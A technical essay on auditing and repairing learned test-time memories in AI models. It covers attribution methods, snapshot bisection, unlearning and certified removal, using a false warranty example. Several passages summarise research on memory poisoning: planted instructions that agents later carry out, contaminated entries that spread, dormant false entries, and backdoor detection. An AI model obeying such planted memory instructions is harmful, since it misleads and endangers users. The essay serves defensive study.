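No published study appears to have read out what a Titans-type memory has stored. *Titans Revisited* (2025) reports that the original work came without code and left several design choices unclear. This is one obstacle, because other researchers had to rebuild the system before they could study it.

The closest work is *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers* (2026), which examines how two trained fast-weight memories, TTT-Linear and TTT-MLP, revise an association when an old key receives a new value. The pump's memory has to make the same kind of revision when a correct document follows the brochure. The paper found that the standard update equations don't fully describe the released systems, so an operator who interprets a delta by the published formula could misread it. The paper recommends inspecting the objective the software actually uses and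 measuring its gradients on real data.

Projection onto the vocabulary may also fail. It suits the last feed-forward layer because that layer's output is used almost directly to score tokens. In Titans, the memory can supply extra context, act as one layer among others, or feed its output through a gate, and the model usually processes that output further. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) adds that storing values under keys isn't guaranteed to help predict the next token. The numbers for "five years" inside the memory may therefore not resemble those for any word, even though they change the final answer. Projection is more promising for Tandon and colleagues' design, whose updates train late feed-forward layers to predict text, but this is also untested.

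The operator could also send the warranty question to the memory and compare the result with the values that the model computes for "two years" and "five years". *Decision Titan* (2026), which uses such a memory to choose actions instead of writing text, explains that a query close to an earlier key can retrieve the value stored there. The comparison might be ambiguous, though. *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (2026) disputes the common view that these memories store and retrieve separate key-value pairs, and likens them to linear attention, which blends values stored under similar keys.

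Setting up a system to describe changes in words might be easier for memory updates than it was for fine-tuned models. Goel and colleagues had to create thousands of adapters with known topics, whereas an update log that keeps deltas already pairs each delta with the text that caused it. But the text would only be a starting point for the training labels, because the memory may have kept just part of it.

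The assistant may write to its memory as it reads test questions, so the operator should put each question to a fresh copy. It is safer to let the copy write normally, because switching off writing could distort the results. In *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, stopping all fast-weight updates raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, to more than four times its normal level.

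### Many small updates

A fine-tuned model usually has one delta to inspect, while a busy memory might have 10,000 a day. Bulut's reviewer took about 12 seconds per page, so reviewing every update one at a time would take more than 32 hours for each day of use. Diff Mining would have to process 300 million tokens a day at its usual settings. The operator could ask the system a few quick questions after every update and keep the slower methods for updates from new or untrusted sources.

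Checking updates one at a time can also miss harm that builds up gradually. Suppose the false answer "five years" starts with odds of 1 to 20 relative to the correct answer, "two years", and each of 200 misleading updates raises its relative logit by 0.02. Each update multiplies the odds by only about 1.02, which normal variation could easily hide. Together they multiply the odds by about 55, to nearly 3 to 1, making the false answer more likely than the correct one.

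The operator therefore needs to compare the current memory with snapshots from last week and last month, as well as with the one just before the latest update. But over a longer period, methods that search for unknown changes have to find a bad change among many more legitimate ones. Bulut's reviewer found 15 of 16 backdoors when 22% of the training examples were poisoned, but only 11 of 16 when the share was 4%. A single brochure among 5,000 updates is 0.02%. A fixed question about the pump's warranty avoids this problem because it tests the same fact however much else the memory has learned, but somebody has to think of including it beforehand.

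## Tracing a behaviour to the update and source behind it

A fixed question can show that the assistant now gives the wrong warranty, but not how that happened. The operator has to work out which update produced the false answer, and then which person, document or process produced that update. If the system kept provenance, the operator can look up the source in the update's log entry. Finding the update is harder. No log records how much each write contributed to a later answer, so the operator has to estimate it.

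Searching the logged text for "warranty" is a sensible start, but it may return hundreds of documents, including many that barely affected the memory, and it may miss one that gives the warranty period in other words, such as "covered until 2031".

### Bisection over snapshots

Programmers often use bisection to find the change that broke a program. They test a version from halfway through its history, then repeat the test on whichever half contains the fault. The same method works on snapshots of a memory. Suppose the assistant gave the right warranty before a series of 1,024 updates and gives the wrong one after it. The operator asks the same question using the snapshot from after update 512. If the answer is already wrong, the cause is in the first 512 updates, and otherwise it is in the last 512. Each test halves the number of possible updates, so ten tests leave one. The 5,000 updates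 in the pump example would take 13 tests.

With hourly snapshots, the operator first finds the hour in which the answer changed, then replays that hour's updates to recreate the memory states between the two snapshots.

Bisection needs no mathematics and no access to gradients, but it assumes that the behaviour appears once and stays. A gradual change breaks this assumption. In the earlier example, 200 misleading updates each raise the relative logit of "five years" by 0.02, starting from odds of 1 to 20. The false answer overtakes the true one at the 150th update, so bisection picks out that update, although it contributed no more than any other. Removing only that update would still leave the false answer ahead by almost 3 to 1.

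Bisection can also go wrong when an effect disappears and returns. Suppose a brochure introduces the false figure at update 300, a correct document overwrites it at 400, and a dealer's web page brings it back at 900. The test at 512 gives the right answer, so bisection searches the later half and finds only the web page. If another correction arrives before the operator investigates, the current memory also gives the right answer, so the search range has to end at the version that misinformed the customer.

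Redundant sources are a problem even when the answer changes only once. If the brochure and the web page both say five years, bisection finds whichever came first, and removing it may not correct the answer. The operator can replay the log without that update and bisect again until the false answer is gone, but each round requires another replay.

### Leaving one update out

A more precise way to define an update's contribution is to compare the memory with the one that would exist without it. This is *leave-one-out influence*:

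influence of update i = ℓ(M₋ᵢ; q) − ℓ(M; q)

Here M is the current memory, M₋ᵢ is the reference memory without update i, and ℓ is the loss on a question q paired with the answer under investigation. The loss is low when the model is likely to give that answer. If q pairs the warranty question with the false answer "five years", a positive influence means that update i made that answer more likely.

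The operator can measure one update's influence on the behaviour by replaying the log without that update. Doing this for all 5,000 updates would mean rerunning about 12.5 million updates, equivalent to 2,500 complete replays. Researchers have therefore developed ways to estimate influence from gradients.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics. It estimates the effect of removing a training example z from a model trained on n examples:

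influence of z ≈ (1/n) ∇ℓ(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Both gradients are those of the finished model. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It captures how much changing the weights in each direction would raise the loss on the other examples. The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of a smooth, strictly convex loss, which has only one lowest point. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, the estimates closely matched the results of actual retraining. For a neural network with only 2,616 weights that had not finished converging, the correlation between estimates and retraining results was still 0.86 among the 100 most influential examples.

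A neural memory fits these assumptions poorly because it usually processes each input once, never converges to a minimum, and gradually loses old content. The formula also uses only the final weights, so two copies of a document get the same score even if the memory processed one yesterday and the other a year ago.

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, instead followed the model through training. In its ideal form, their method, TracIn, adds up how much the loss on q fell at each step that used z. The scores of all the examples then sum to the total fall in loss. For small steps, each fall is approximately a product of two gradients:

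TracIn(z, q) = Σ θₜ ∇ℓ(Mₜ; q) · ∇ℓ(Mₜ; z)

The sum covers the steps that used z, and θₜ is the step size. Evaluating the gradients only at saved checkpoints takes less compute. According to the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), the ideal form assumes one example per step and no momentum. In Titans, momentum carries the effect of earlier inputs into each step, so part of the fall in loss is due to them.

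TracIn also doesn't account for what later updates would have done without z. In the two-weight memory from earlier, the bad update raised the answer to the good key from 0 to 0.6, and the good update then raised it to 1. The bad update cut the squared error on the good key from 1 to 0.16, so ideal TracIn gives it 84% of the credit for the correct answer. But replaying the good update alone also gives 1, so the bad update's leave-one-out influence on that answer is zero.

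### Following an update through later ones

To account for order, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, ask what would have happened if one example had been missing from the particular step that used it, with every other step unchanged. They approximate the answer with a formula that carries the example's effect through all the later steps:

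influence ≈ θₛ ∇ℓ(M_T; q)ᵀ (I − θ_{T−1}H_{T−1}) … (I − θₛ₊₁Hₛ₊₁) ∇ℓ(Mₛ; z)

The memory read z at step s, and M_T is its final state. Each factor in brackets describes how one later step changes the effect of step s. For a memory that follows the delta rule with full-sized steps, each factor is the matrix I − kkᵀ that carried the bad delta forward in the earlier example. The carried delta in that example was (0.64, −0.48), which adds 0.64 to the answer at the bad key and nothing at the good one. Replay shows exactly the same difference.

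Wang and colleagues work backwards through training and store a compressed version of each example's carried effect. Scoring an example on a new question then takes one multiplication of two lists of numbers. This would suit an operator who can't know in advance which answers customers will complain about. For a language model with 410 million parameters trained on 1% of a large text collection, the stored effects took up 171 GB.

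The formula also shows that an example loses influence when similar material follows it, because the later material would have taught the model much the same thing. This isn't forgetting, since the model may still answer correctly. The method's estimates closely matched leave-one-out retraining, but they were checked only on a small network that classifies digits. The derivation covers plain gradient descent, so a Titans memory would need extra terms for momentum and forgetting.

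*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) removes most of the approximation. It fixes the starting weights, the order of the data and every other source of randomness. It then works backwards from the final answer, calculating at each training step how the answer depends on the weights before that step and on how much each example in that step counts. This gives the exact rate at which the answer would change if one example counted slightly less in that run.

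MAGIC requires the states the model passed through, which an operator could recreate from snapshots and an update log. It takes about three to five times as long as the original training for each question, so it is better suited to investigating one serious complaint than to explaining every answer. It also works only if the model's behaviour varies smoothly with small changes to an example's strength, and some training procedures need adjusting to achieve this. Ilyas and Engstrom tested it on ordinary training and fine-tuning, not on a memory written during use.

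### When two sources each suffice

Even an exact rate of change can mislead when two documents say the same thing. Take a memory with one weight, starting at zero, that follows the delta rule with full-sized steps. The brochure writes the value 1, standing for "five years", and the dealer's page later writes the same value under the same key. If the brochure's update has strength a and the page's has strength b, the memory's answer is

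a + b(1 − a) = a + b − ab

With both documents at full strength, the answer is 1, and it stays 1 if either one's strength is set to zero. Each document therefore has a leave-one-out influence of zero, although together they are the whole cause of the false answer. MAGIC also gives each a score of zero, because slightly weakening one has no effect when both are at full strength. Adding the two scores would predict that removing both documents changes nothing, but doing so removes the false answer.

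Smaller steps make this error less extreme. With half-sized steps, the answer is 0.75 and each document's score is 0.25. Adding the scores gives a predicted drop of 0.5 if both documents are removed, but the answer would fall by the full 0.75.

The *Shapley value*, from game theory, handles joint causes differently. It is the average of what a source contributes when the sources are added one at a time, taken over every possible order. If the brochure is added first, it contributes 1 and the page contributes 0. If the page is added first, the contributions are reversed. Averaging the two orders gives each document half the credit.

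| Method | Brochure, read first | Dealer's page, read second |
|---|---|---|
| Bisection | Found | Missed |
| Ideal TracIn | 1 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 |
| MAGIC | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ |

If two suppliers each provide a document that is enough to produce the same false answer, it is reasonable to assign each half the responsibility. But that split doesn't predict the result of a repair, since removing one document would leave the false answer in place. With 50 such documents, each would get 2%, and an operator looking only for large scores could overlook them all. For a rollback, the operator needs to find a group of updates whose joint removal restores the right answer.

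Calculating an exact Shapley value requires testing every combination of sources, which is more than a million combinations for 20 suspected sources. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by calculating a Shapley value within each training step and adding up the results. On a small language model, the simpler version took hardly longer than ordinary training, and a version that accounts for interactions took about twice as long. Both versions require the behaviour being traced to be specified before training starts, but an operator could specify it later and replay the log.

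However, this shortcut divides credit only among examples in the same step. If the memory processed the brochure on Monday and the dealer's page on Thursday, the page's step would change nothing, so the brochure would get all the credit, as with TracIn. The simpler version is mathematically the same as TracIn's gradient formula.

An operator can also learn the joint effects from experiments. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, retrain a model on various combinations of sources, then fit a formula that can include terms such as −ab. When they fine-tuned a model on factual associations, the formula explained 66.8% of the variation in results for combinations not used to fit it, compared with 57.9% for a formula with one fixed score per source. An operator could try this on a few dozen suspected sources, grouped by supplier or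 user, but each experiment would be another replay.

### How well the estimates predict retraining

Researchers usually test an attribution method by removing a random group of training examples, retraining the model, and comparing the result with the method's prediction. They repeat this for many groups, and a correlation of 1 means the method ranked all the results correctly. Ilyas and Engstrom tested the attribution method MAGIC on Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters. When they removed random sets of 1% of the fine-tuning examples, MAGIC's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the results. Two widely used approximations to influence functions, TRAK and EK-FAC, did no better than guessing. MAGIC became less accurate as the removed share rose to 20%, because its estimates assume a small change.

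Randomness in training makes such tests difficult. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, compared the variation caused by random training choices with that caused by the data. The random variation was typically 3.4 times as large for a small image classifier and 0.39 times as large for GPT-2. By their formula, if researchers retrained once per group, even a perfect attribution method would reach a correlation of only about 0.48 on the classifier and 0.85 on GPT-2. Testing single examples is harder still, and *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 training runs to measure the effect of removing each of 50 examples from GPT-2's training data.

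Unlike ordinary learning from experience, an exact replay of a neural memory avoids this noise because it repeats the original random choices. *RL-IF* (2026) studied simulated robots whose behaviour affects the data they collect next. It found the effects of single records too faint to test directly, so the tests removed groups of 4,096 records instead. Methods that followed a record's effect into later training predicted the results much better than TracIn did.

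The recent test most relevant to the pump case concerns facts with several sources. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model with 4 billion parameters on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. In one task, the model learned made-up functions that always return the same value. TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time when one document taught each fact, but when 50 documents did, fewer than 10% of the right documents appeared among its top 50. EK-FAC's success rate fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the test questions reduced TRAK's success to nearly zero.

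One cause is the standard training loss. Its gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives to the correct word. When p is 99%, only a hundredth of the gradient remains, even if that word states the fact under investigation. Averaging over the whole document weakens it further. Yu and colleagues switched to a loss without this factor and counted only the most influential words in each document, typically ten. Across six methods, these changes raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

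They also tested the change of loss on a separate set of real facts, by deleting the highest-ranked documents and retraining the model. With the most documents deleted, the change increased the drop in accuracy on those facts from 8% to 40% for TRAK. For EK-FAC, both changes together increased the drop from 30% to 46%. So the model kept much of the knowledge even when documents were deleted using the best ranking.

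Word search did well at finding the invented facts, because their unusual names appeared in both the questions and the documents. It did badly when the texts shared little wording. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* tested whether each method could start from a newly written text and find a Wikipedia passage on a similar topic among about 320,000 passages. On average, word search ranked the right passage about 20,900th, influence functions ranked it 292nd, and the Shapley method ranked it 142nd. An operator could use word search and these attribution methods to list suspects. Neither kind of search tests whether the suspects caused the answer, so the operator would then need to replay the log without them.

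### Sources, descendants and dormant entries

Once the operator has found the update, its provenance may lead only to an intermediate source, such as a stored reply in which the assistant repeated "five years". The operator then has to trace the reply back to the memory read that supplied the figure, and from there to the brochure. If an update covers several documents, the operator has to test each one separately. Practice material that a model generates during a sleep phase may have no single source.

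These problems are more serious when somebody contaminates a memory deliberately. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) showed that a false entry in an assistant's text memory can have no effect at first, then affect a later conversation in which the original document no longer appears. A test right after the write could easily miss it. But once the harm is known, the operator can test old snapshots with the question that triggers it.

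In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured how contaminated entries spread through five text memories for AI agents. They placed one harmful instruction in material that an agent read, then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. They compared memory snapshots from before and after the first write to identify the original contaminated entries. This let them tell whether the agent later retrieved an original or a descendant, meaning an entry that a later write had created or altered to include the instruction. They used a language model to check whether each entry contained the instruction word for word, reworded or in part.

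All five memories produced descendants. In 18% to 40% of the later tasks where agents retrieved contaminated material, depending on the system, they retrieved at least one descendant, usually together with an original. Deleting only the original entries would therefore have left copies behind. The tests also showed that an entry can go unnoticed for a long time. One system, Graphiti, stored some form of the instruction in 98% of runs but retrieved it in only 33% of later tasks. Across the five systems, agents that retrieved the instruction carried it out in only 14% to 24% of tasks. These figures are for a basic version of the instruction. After Yang and colleagues refined its wording for each system, agents carried it out in 29% to 64% of the tasks where they retrieved it, and they retrieved a descendant in 37% to 63% of those tasks.

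When memories are held in weights, an operator can inspect each delta but can't tell from it which part came from the brochure and which from a later conversation that the brochure influenced. The operator can trace that influence only by using the log's record of which answers from the memory fed into later writes.

Without that record, the original source can look harmless. If a replay leaves out the brochure but keeps the assistant's own statements, the false answer will still return, so the brochure's measured influence will be close to zero.

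## Removing an update approximately when replay costs too much

Replay is the most reliable repair once the operator knows which updates to remove, but it may take days, or the log of later inputs may have gaps. Approximate methods change the current memory directly. For most of them, the amount of computation depends on how much unwanted material there is, not on how much the memory has learned since. The result differs from the reference memory, so the operator needs a rough estimate of the difference. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from image classifiers and fine-tuned language models, because researchers can retrain those without the unwanted data and compare the results.

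### Subtracting logged deltas

Amnesiac unlearning, which Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020) introduced in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, is the simplest of these methods. During training, the developer records which examples went into each batch and saves the delta of every batch that somebody might later want to remove. The removal itself is one subtraction:

M′ = M − Σ Δᵢ

Here M is the current set of weights, and the sum covers every batch i that contained unwanted data. The method also removes the effect of good examples that shared a batch with unwanted ones. In *Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty*, Becker and Liebig (2022) classify the method as imperfect and without guarantees. They also note that two removals in a row give the same result as one combined removal, so an operator could handle requests as they arrive.

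Graves and colleagues acknowledge the main flaw in their method. If a model trains on batches b₀, b₁ and b₂, and the developer then subtracts the delta of b₁, the result differs from a model trained only on b₀ and b₂, because b₂ would have changed the weights differently without b₁. The same error damaged the good fact in the two-weight memory.

When Graves and colleagues tested this on image classifiers, accuracy stayed close to normal when they subtracted the updates from up to 1% of the batches. Beyond that it fell quickly, though a little further training restored it. A membership inference attack, which tries to tell whether a model trained on a particular image, detected 97% of the target images before the subtraction and none afterward. But Graves and colleagues warn that such attacks don't measure how much information remains. After they removed the digit 3 from a classifier of handwritten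 digits, images reconstructed from the weights still hinted at its shape. They did not report how far the resulting model was from one trained without the data.

The other drawback is storage, since saving every delta would take 2 TB a day for the memory in the earlier storage example. The operator could save only the deltas from new or untrusted sources, but would have nothing to subtract when a trusted supplier made a mistake.

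The brochure accounts for one update in 5,000, far below 1%, so subtracting its delta would probably leave the memory working normally. It is less certain that the answer about the pump would then match the reference memory's, because that depends on how many of the thousand later updates concerned the same product and how much of the delta has already decayed.

### Estimating the effect from an earlier snapshot

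An operator who saved no deltas may still have an old snapshot and a copy of the brochure. In *Revisiting the Past*, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025) show how to use these with a method called Model State Arithmetic (MSA). They start from a snapshot C₀, saved before the model saw the unwanted data, and train a copy of it on that data alone to get C₁. The difference between the two is an estimate of what the data did to the model, and they subtract a multiple of it from the current weights:

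M′ = M − a(C₁ − C₀)

If good data is available, they get C₂ by training another copy of C₀ on a sample of that data about as large as the unwanted set. They then add b(C₂ − C₀) to the result to help preserve what the model should keep. The coefficients a and b set the strength of each correction.

For a neural memory, the training step would load an old snapshot into a spare copy and run the brochure through it. An older technique, the task vector, measures the weight change on the current model instead. Rezaei and colleagues suspect that this works less well because the current model has already learned the data. The problem could be worse in a memory whose updates are proportional to surprise. If the memory already returns "five years", processing the brochure again would hardly change its weights, leaving almost nothing to subtract.

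MSA still doesn't account for how the bad update altered later ones. If the snapshot was taken just before the brochure, C₁ − C₀ is the brochure's original delta. In the two-weight memory, the best value of a is 0.64, which corrects the answer to the bad key but leaves the good answer at 0.62 instead of 1.

### Working from the unwanted material alone

Without a usable snapshot or delta, the operator has only the current memory and the brochure. The usual approach is then gradient ascent, which lowers the probability p(y|x) of a text y after a prompt x by minimizing

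L = average of log p(y|x)

over the unwanted examples. This loss has no lower limit, since the logarithm keeps falling as the probability approaches zero. The gradient therefore keeps pushing the weights even after the model has stopped giving the unwanted answer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result "catastrophic collapse". In their tests, the model briefly came closer to one retrained without the data, then lost its general abilities and produced gibberish.

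Their alternative, Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), compares the current probability with p₀, the probability before unlearning began:

L = average of (2/β) log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

The gradient of this loss is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β), where r = p/p₀. At the start r is 1, so the multiplier is 1. With β = 1, it falls to 0.18 once the probability has dropped to a tenth of its original value, and to 0.02 at a hundredth. NPO therefore slows down on examples it has already suppressed. When β is close to zero, the multiplier stays near 1 and NPO behaves almost like gradient ascent.

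Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier, NPO moves toward collapse exponentially more slowly. They also tested it on TOFU, a benchmark in which a language model learns about 200 invented authors and must then forget some of them. Combined with ordinary training on the authors to be kept, NPO gave reasonable results even when the model had to forget half of the data, whereas earlier methods struggled to forget a tenth.

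But making an answer unlikely is different from removing a document's influence. The reference memory might give "five years" a moderate probability, because many pumps do have five-year warranties. Pushing that probability toward zero would overshoot, and the assistant might say "six years" instead of "two years". Any false claims from the brochure that the operator didn't include in the unwanted examples would also remain in the memory.

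The order of training also affects suppression. Yu and colleagues had models unlearn a set of safety refusals and found that the lost probability sometimes went to paraphrases of the refusals and sometimes to other content, depending on when the model had learned the refusals. They scored each method by how far it reduced the average log-probability of a refusal and 20 rewordings. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, NPO reduced this average by 2.2 to 3.4 when other training had followed the refusals, but by only 0.7 when the model had learned them last. On a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters that had learned the refusals last, both gradient ascent and NPO made them more likely. An operator who catches a bad update quickly would face this harder case. Suppressed knowledge can also return after a little more training, which relearning tests are designed to detect.

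### How close the results come to the reference

To compare MSA with these methods, Rezaei and colleagues also trained the reference model. In one test, a 7-billion-parameter language model had to forget 20 of the 200 TOFU authors. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer was closest to the true answer, the reference model's answer, or one of several other wrong answers.

| Method | True answer gone | Closest to the reference model's answer | Knowledge of other authors kept |
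|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 14% | 94% |
| MSA, latest snapshot | 84% | 42% | 82% |
| NPO | 71% | 30% | 76% |
| Gradient ascent with training on kept data | 45% | 23% | 83% |
| RMU | 92% | 8% | 94% |

RMU, which alters the model's internal representations of the unwanted material, looks best if the only aims are to forget some authors and keep the rest. However, it often made the model refuse to answer, which the reference model rarely did, and a refusal could reveal that somebody had asked for the information to be deleted. MSA came closest to the reference model but still matched it on fewer than half the questions. This may understate MSA's success, because the reference model can only guess about authors missing from its training data, and another model trained without them might guess differently.

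The RESTOR benchmark is more like the pump case because it trains a model on false statements about real people and things the model could already answer questions about. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 65% of the test questions correctly before training on the false statements and 44% afterward. MSA raised accuracy to 64%, while NPO raised it to only 48%. Gradient ascent combined with training on kept data lowered accuracy to 26%, so suppressing the false statements did not restore the true ones. On the 7-billion-parameter model, NPO also made the damage slightly worse.

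A removal can go too far and still be scored as a success. On MUSE-Books, where a model has to forget 4 of 29 books, one membership test scored 1.00 before removal and 0.45 for the reference model. MSA scored 0.37 with the latest snapshot and 0.04 with a snapshot from roughly halfway through the model's original training. Rezaei and colleagues count both as full successes because lower means less detectable, but the second is far below the reference. Gradient ascent with training on kept data came closest to the reference, at 0.50, but it scored only 0.45 on knowledge of the books it should have kept, compared with 0.67 for the reference model and 0.65 for MSA.

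For a memory in constant use, the most relevant test is one in which learning continued after the unwanted data. In this test, a small Llama model was trained on facts about the TOFU authors, then on about 20 million tokens of ordinary web text. Rezaei and colleagues measured how closely its answers about the unwanted authors matched those of the reference model, with 1 as a perfect score. MSA scored 0.70 with a snapshot taken before the model learned about the authors, but only about a billionth with one taken after. This is encouraging, although the web text would interfere less with facts about invented authors than a thousand updates from the same company would with facts about its pumps.

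### Certified removal

Certified removal comes with a mathematical guarantee. A method is certified if, for every set O of possible results,

P(removal gives a result in O) ≤ e^ε · P(reference procedure gives a result in O) + δ

and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. The reference procedure never uses the unwanted data, and smaller values of ε and δ make the guarantee stronger. Suppose ε = 1, δ = 0.00001, and the reference procedure has a 10% chance of producing a memory that answers "five years". After a certified removal, the chance is at most about 27%.

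The guarantee doesn't require the memory to work well. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) uses a reference procedure that retrains the model without the unwanted data, then applies the same removal steps to it. If those steps ruined the original and retrained models equally, the result would still be certified.

Certified methods usually rely on random noise, which hides the remaining traces of the unwanted data instead of removing them. The noise also moves the memory further from the reference. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) bounds the expected distance after the noise is added, given a limit on the distance before. This bound grows with the square root of the number of weights. At settings close to those above, a memory with 100 million weights could end up about 100,000 times as far from the reference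 as before.

Koloskova and colleagues spread the noise over many steps so that each step needs less. Each step trains the model on the data to be kept, limits the size of the gradient, and adds a little noise. Ordinary training then recovers lost accuracy. On an image classifier with 20,000 weights, this method reached 40% accuracy in 10 passes through the data, compared with 18 for retraining from scratch. The relative advantage was smaller at 50% accuracy, which took 23 passes compared with 30. They acknowledge that the method is harder to apply to models with very many weights.

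In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) tried the same method on a small vision transformer. Its accuracy fell from 88% to below 20% and did not recover after 300 steps of further training. Adding noise to one block of weights at a time made the drop in accuracy considerably smaller.

Dolgova and Stich also explain why a guarantee that covers every possible starting point can hardly save time. It would have to hold even for a model with random weights, so a procedure that could turn the trained model into a good certified one in 100 steps would have to do nearly as well from random weights. That would be a way to retrain in 100 steps. They therefore base the noise on how far apart the original and retrained models are likely to be. An operator could estimate that distance for a neural memory with a few test replays,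 but the certificate would be only as reliable as the estimate.

Most other certified methods rely on assumptions that don't hold for a multilayer memory. Many require a convex loss, which has no separate minima for training to settle in, or a known limit on how quickly the gradient can change. The survey *SoK* (2026) calls non-convexity a key barrier for deep networks. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) adjusts the noise to the example being removed, which would suit a brochure that had little effect. But for training that includes random noise, the paper gives a full guarantee only for ridge regression, a simple linear method.

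A linear layer often needs no noise. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) used a formula to remove 200 examples from the final linear layer of an image classifier, and the resulting weights matched those of a layer retrained without them to within 10⁻¹¹. On one set of images, each removal was about 400 times as fast as retraining. The earlier layers stayed frozen, so the linear layer's inputs did not depend on the removed examples.

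### Forgetting during use

*Forget, Anticipate and Adapt* (Modi, Noel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that removes its own earlier updates while running. The system labels objects in video and adapts its weights to the scene as the video plays. Frames of a street from ten minutes ago are little help in labelling objects inside a shop, so the system should adapt only to a limited window of recent frames. The standard method resets the weights and retrains on every frame in the window each time a new frame arrives, which amounts to restoration followed by a short replay.

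Modi and colleagues replace this with what they call a Memory Restoration Mechanism. Before the model adapts to a frame, the system caches the features that the model computes for it, meaning the internal numbers that describe the image. When the frame leaves the window, the system gives it to the current model again, along with its position in the video. It then measures the squared difference between the new features and the cached ones:

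ℓ = ‖f_now(x, s) − f_before(x, s)‖²

Here x is the frame and s is its position. The system takes one gradient step to reduce this difference, so that the model responds to the old frame more like it did before adapting to it.

On one set of videos, the new system scored 45.1 for outlining individual objects, versus the standard method's 37.6, and took 0.7 seconds per frame instead of 4.1. On videos of up to three hours, the standard method became less accurate after about 50 minutes, while the new one remained stable. These improvements aren't due to the forgetting step alone, because the new system also predicts the next frame and skips adaptation when little has changed.

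These tests measured how well the system labels video, not how completely it forgets. Modi and colleagues did not compare its weights or features with those of a model that had never adapted to the old frame. Scoring higher than the standard method is good for the user, but it doesn't show that the system's weights end up similar to that model's.

A company could adapt the idea by recording the memory's answers to a set of questions before processing each untrusted document, then training the memory back toward those answers if the document turns out to be false. This would work best soon after the mistake. Suppose the assistant had no information about the pump before the brochure, and later learned the correct figure, "two years", from another document. Training the memory back toward its old answer would erase the correct figure too.

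### Choosing a method

The choice depends first on what the operator saved and how much the memory has learned since.

| Available records | Later updates | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot and complete log | Few enough to rerun | Replay |
| Delta of the bad update | Few, mostly on other subjects | Subtract the delta, reduced to allow for decay |
| Earlier snapshot and the bad document, but gaps in the log | Many | MSA |
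| Only the bad document | Any number | NPO, mixed with training on good material |

Carrying the delta forward is better than subtracting it directly if the memory has a single layer and the operator has the delta and all the later keys and settings. An operator who has only the bad document should treat the result as suppression and keep checking whether the false answer returns.

The acceptable error depends on the reason for the removal. If the update contained a wrong warranty period, it may be enough that the assistant says "two years" however a customer words the question, and that its answers about other products haven't changed. An approximate method could also correct the live memory within minutes while a replay runs on a separate copy. For a private letter that someone has asked the company to delete, good answers are not enough, because traces of the letter could remain in the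 weights. No certified method has yet worked on a large multilayer memory without a serious loss of accuracy, so the company should plan for replay or keep such material in a separate adapter.

The operator can estimate the error in advance by testing the approximate method on a harmless update from the past few hours, which replay can still remove quickly. They would remove the update once by replay and once by the approximate method, then compare the two memories' answers. Repeating this with updates from a day ago and a week ago would show how quickly the approximation gets worse, and so how long after a mistake the method is still safe to use.

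## Undoing edits from the weights alone

An operator who kept no snapshots, deltas or log has only the memory's current weights, and in general can't recover the earlier weights from them. Researchers have still undone some changes to language models from the weights alone, because common editing methods leave a regular and unusually strong pattern there. They see this mainly as a defence against tampering, since anyone can edit a public model to give a false answer and then pass it on.

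### How ROME writes a fact

The best-studied editor is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, after tracing where a model retrieves facts. They gave GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 1,000 statements to complete, such as "The Space Needle is located in the city of". Scrambling the subject's name with random noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. When they then restored internal states one at a time, a single middle-layer state at the last token of the subject's name brought back 8.7 points, and most of that effect came from feed-forward layers.

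ROME therefore changes one feed-forward matrix, W, in a middle layer. The key k is the matrix's usual input when the model reads the subject's name, averaged over several short random introductions. The value v is an output that makes the model give the new answer, which ROME finds by gradient descent. The edited matrix is

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk) = v, so the matrix returns the new value for that key. C describes how the keys in ordinary text are distributed, and using its inverse concentrates the change in directions that other keys rarely use. If C were the identity matrix and k had length 1, the change would be (v − Wk)kᵀ, which is one delta-rule write with step size 1.

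The change to the weights is a column of numbers multiplied by a row, so all its rows are multiples of the same row. Such a matrix is called rank-one, and its singular value decomposition has only one nonzero component, however many weights the change alters.

### Recovering the inserted answer

In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to work out the answer an edit had inserted without knowing the question. Their method, EditScope, places an edited matrix in its usual position in the model and inputs five meaningless tokens instead of a question. It then trains the other weights in that layer until the model produces the inserted answer. They trained it on 600 matrices, each with a different edit, and tested it on new ones.

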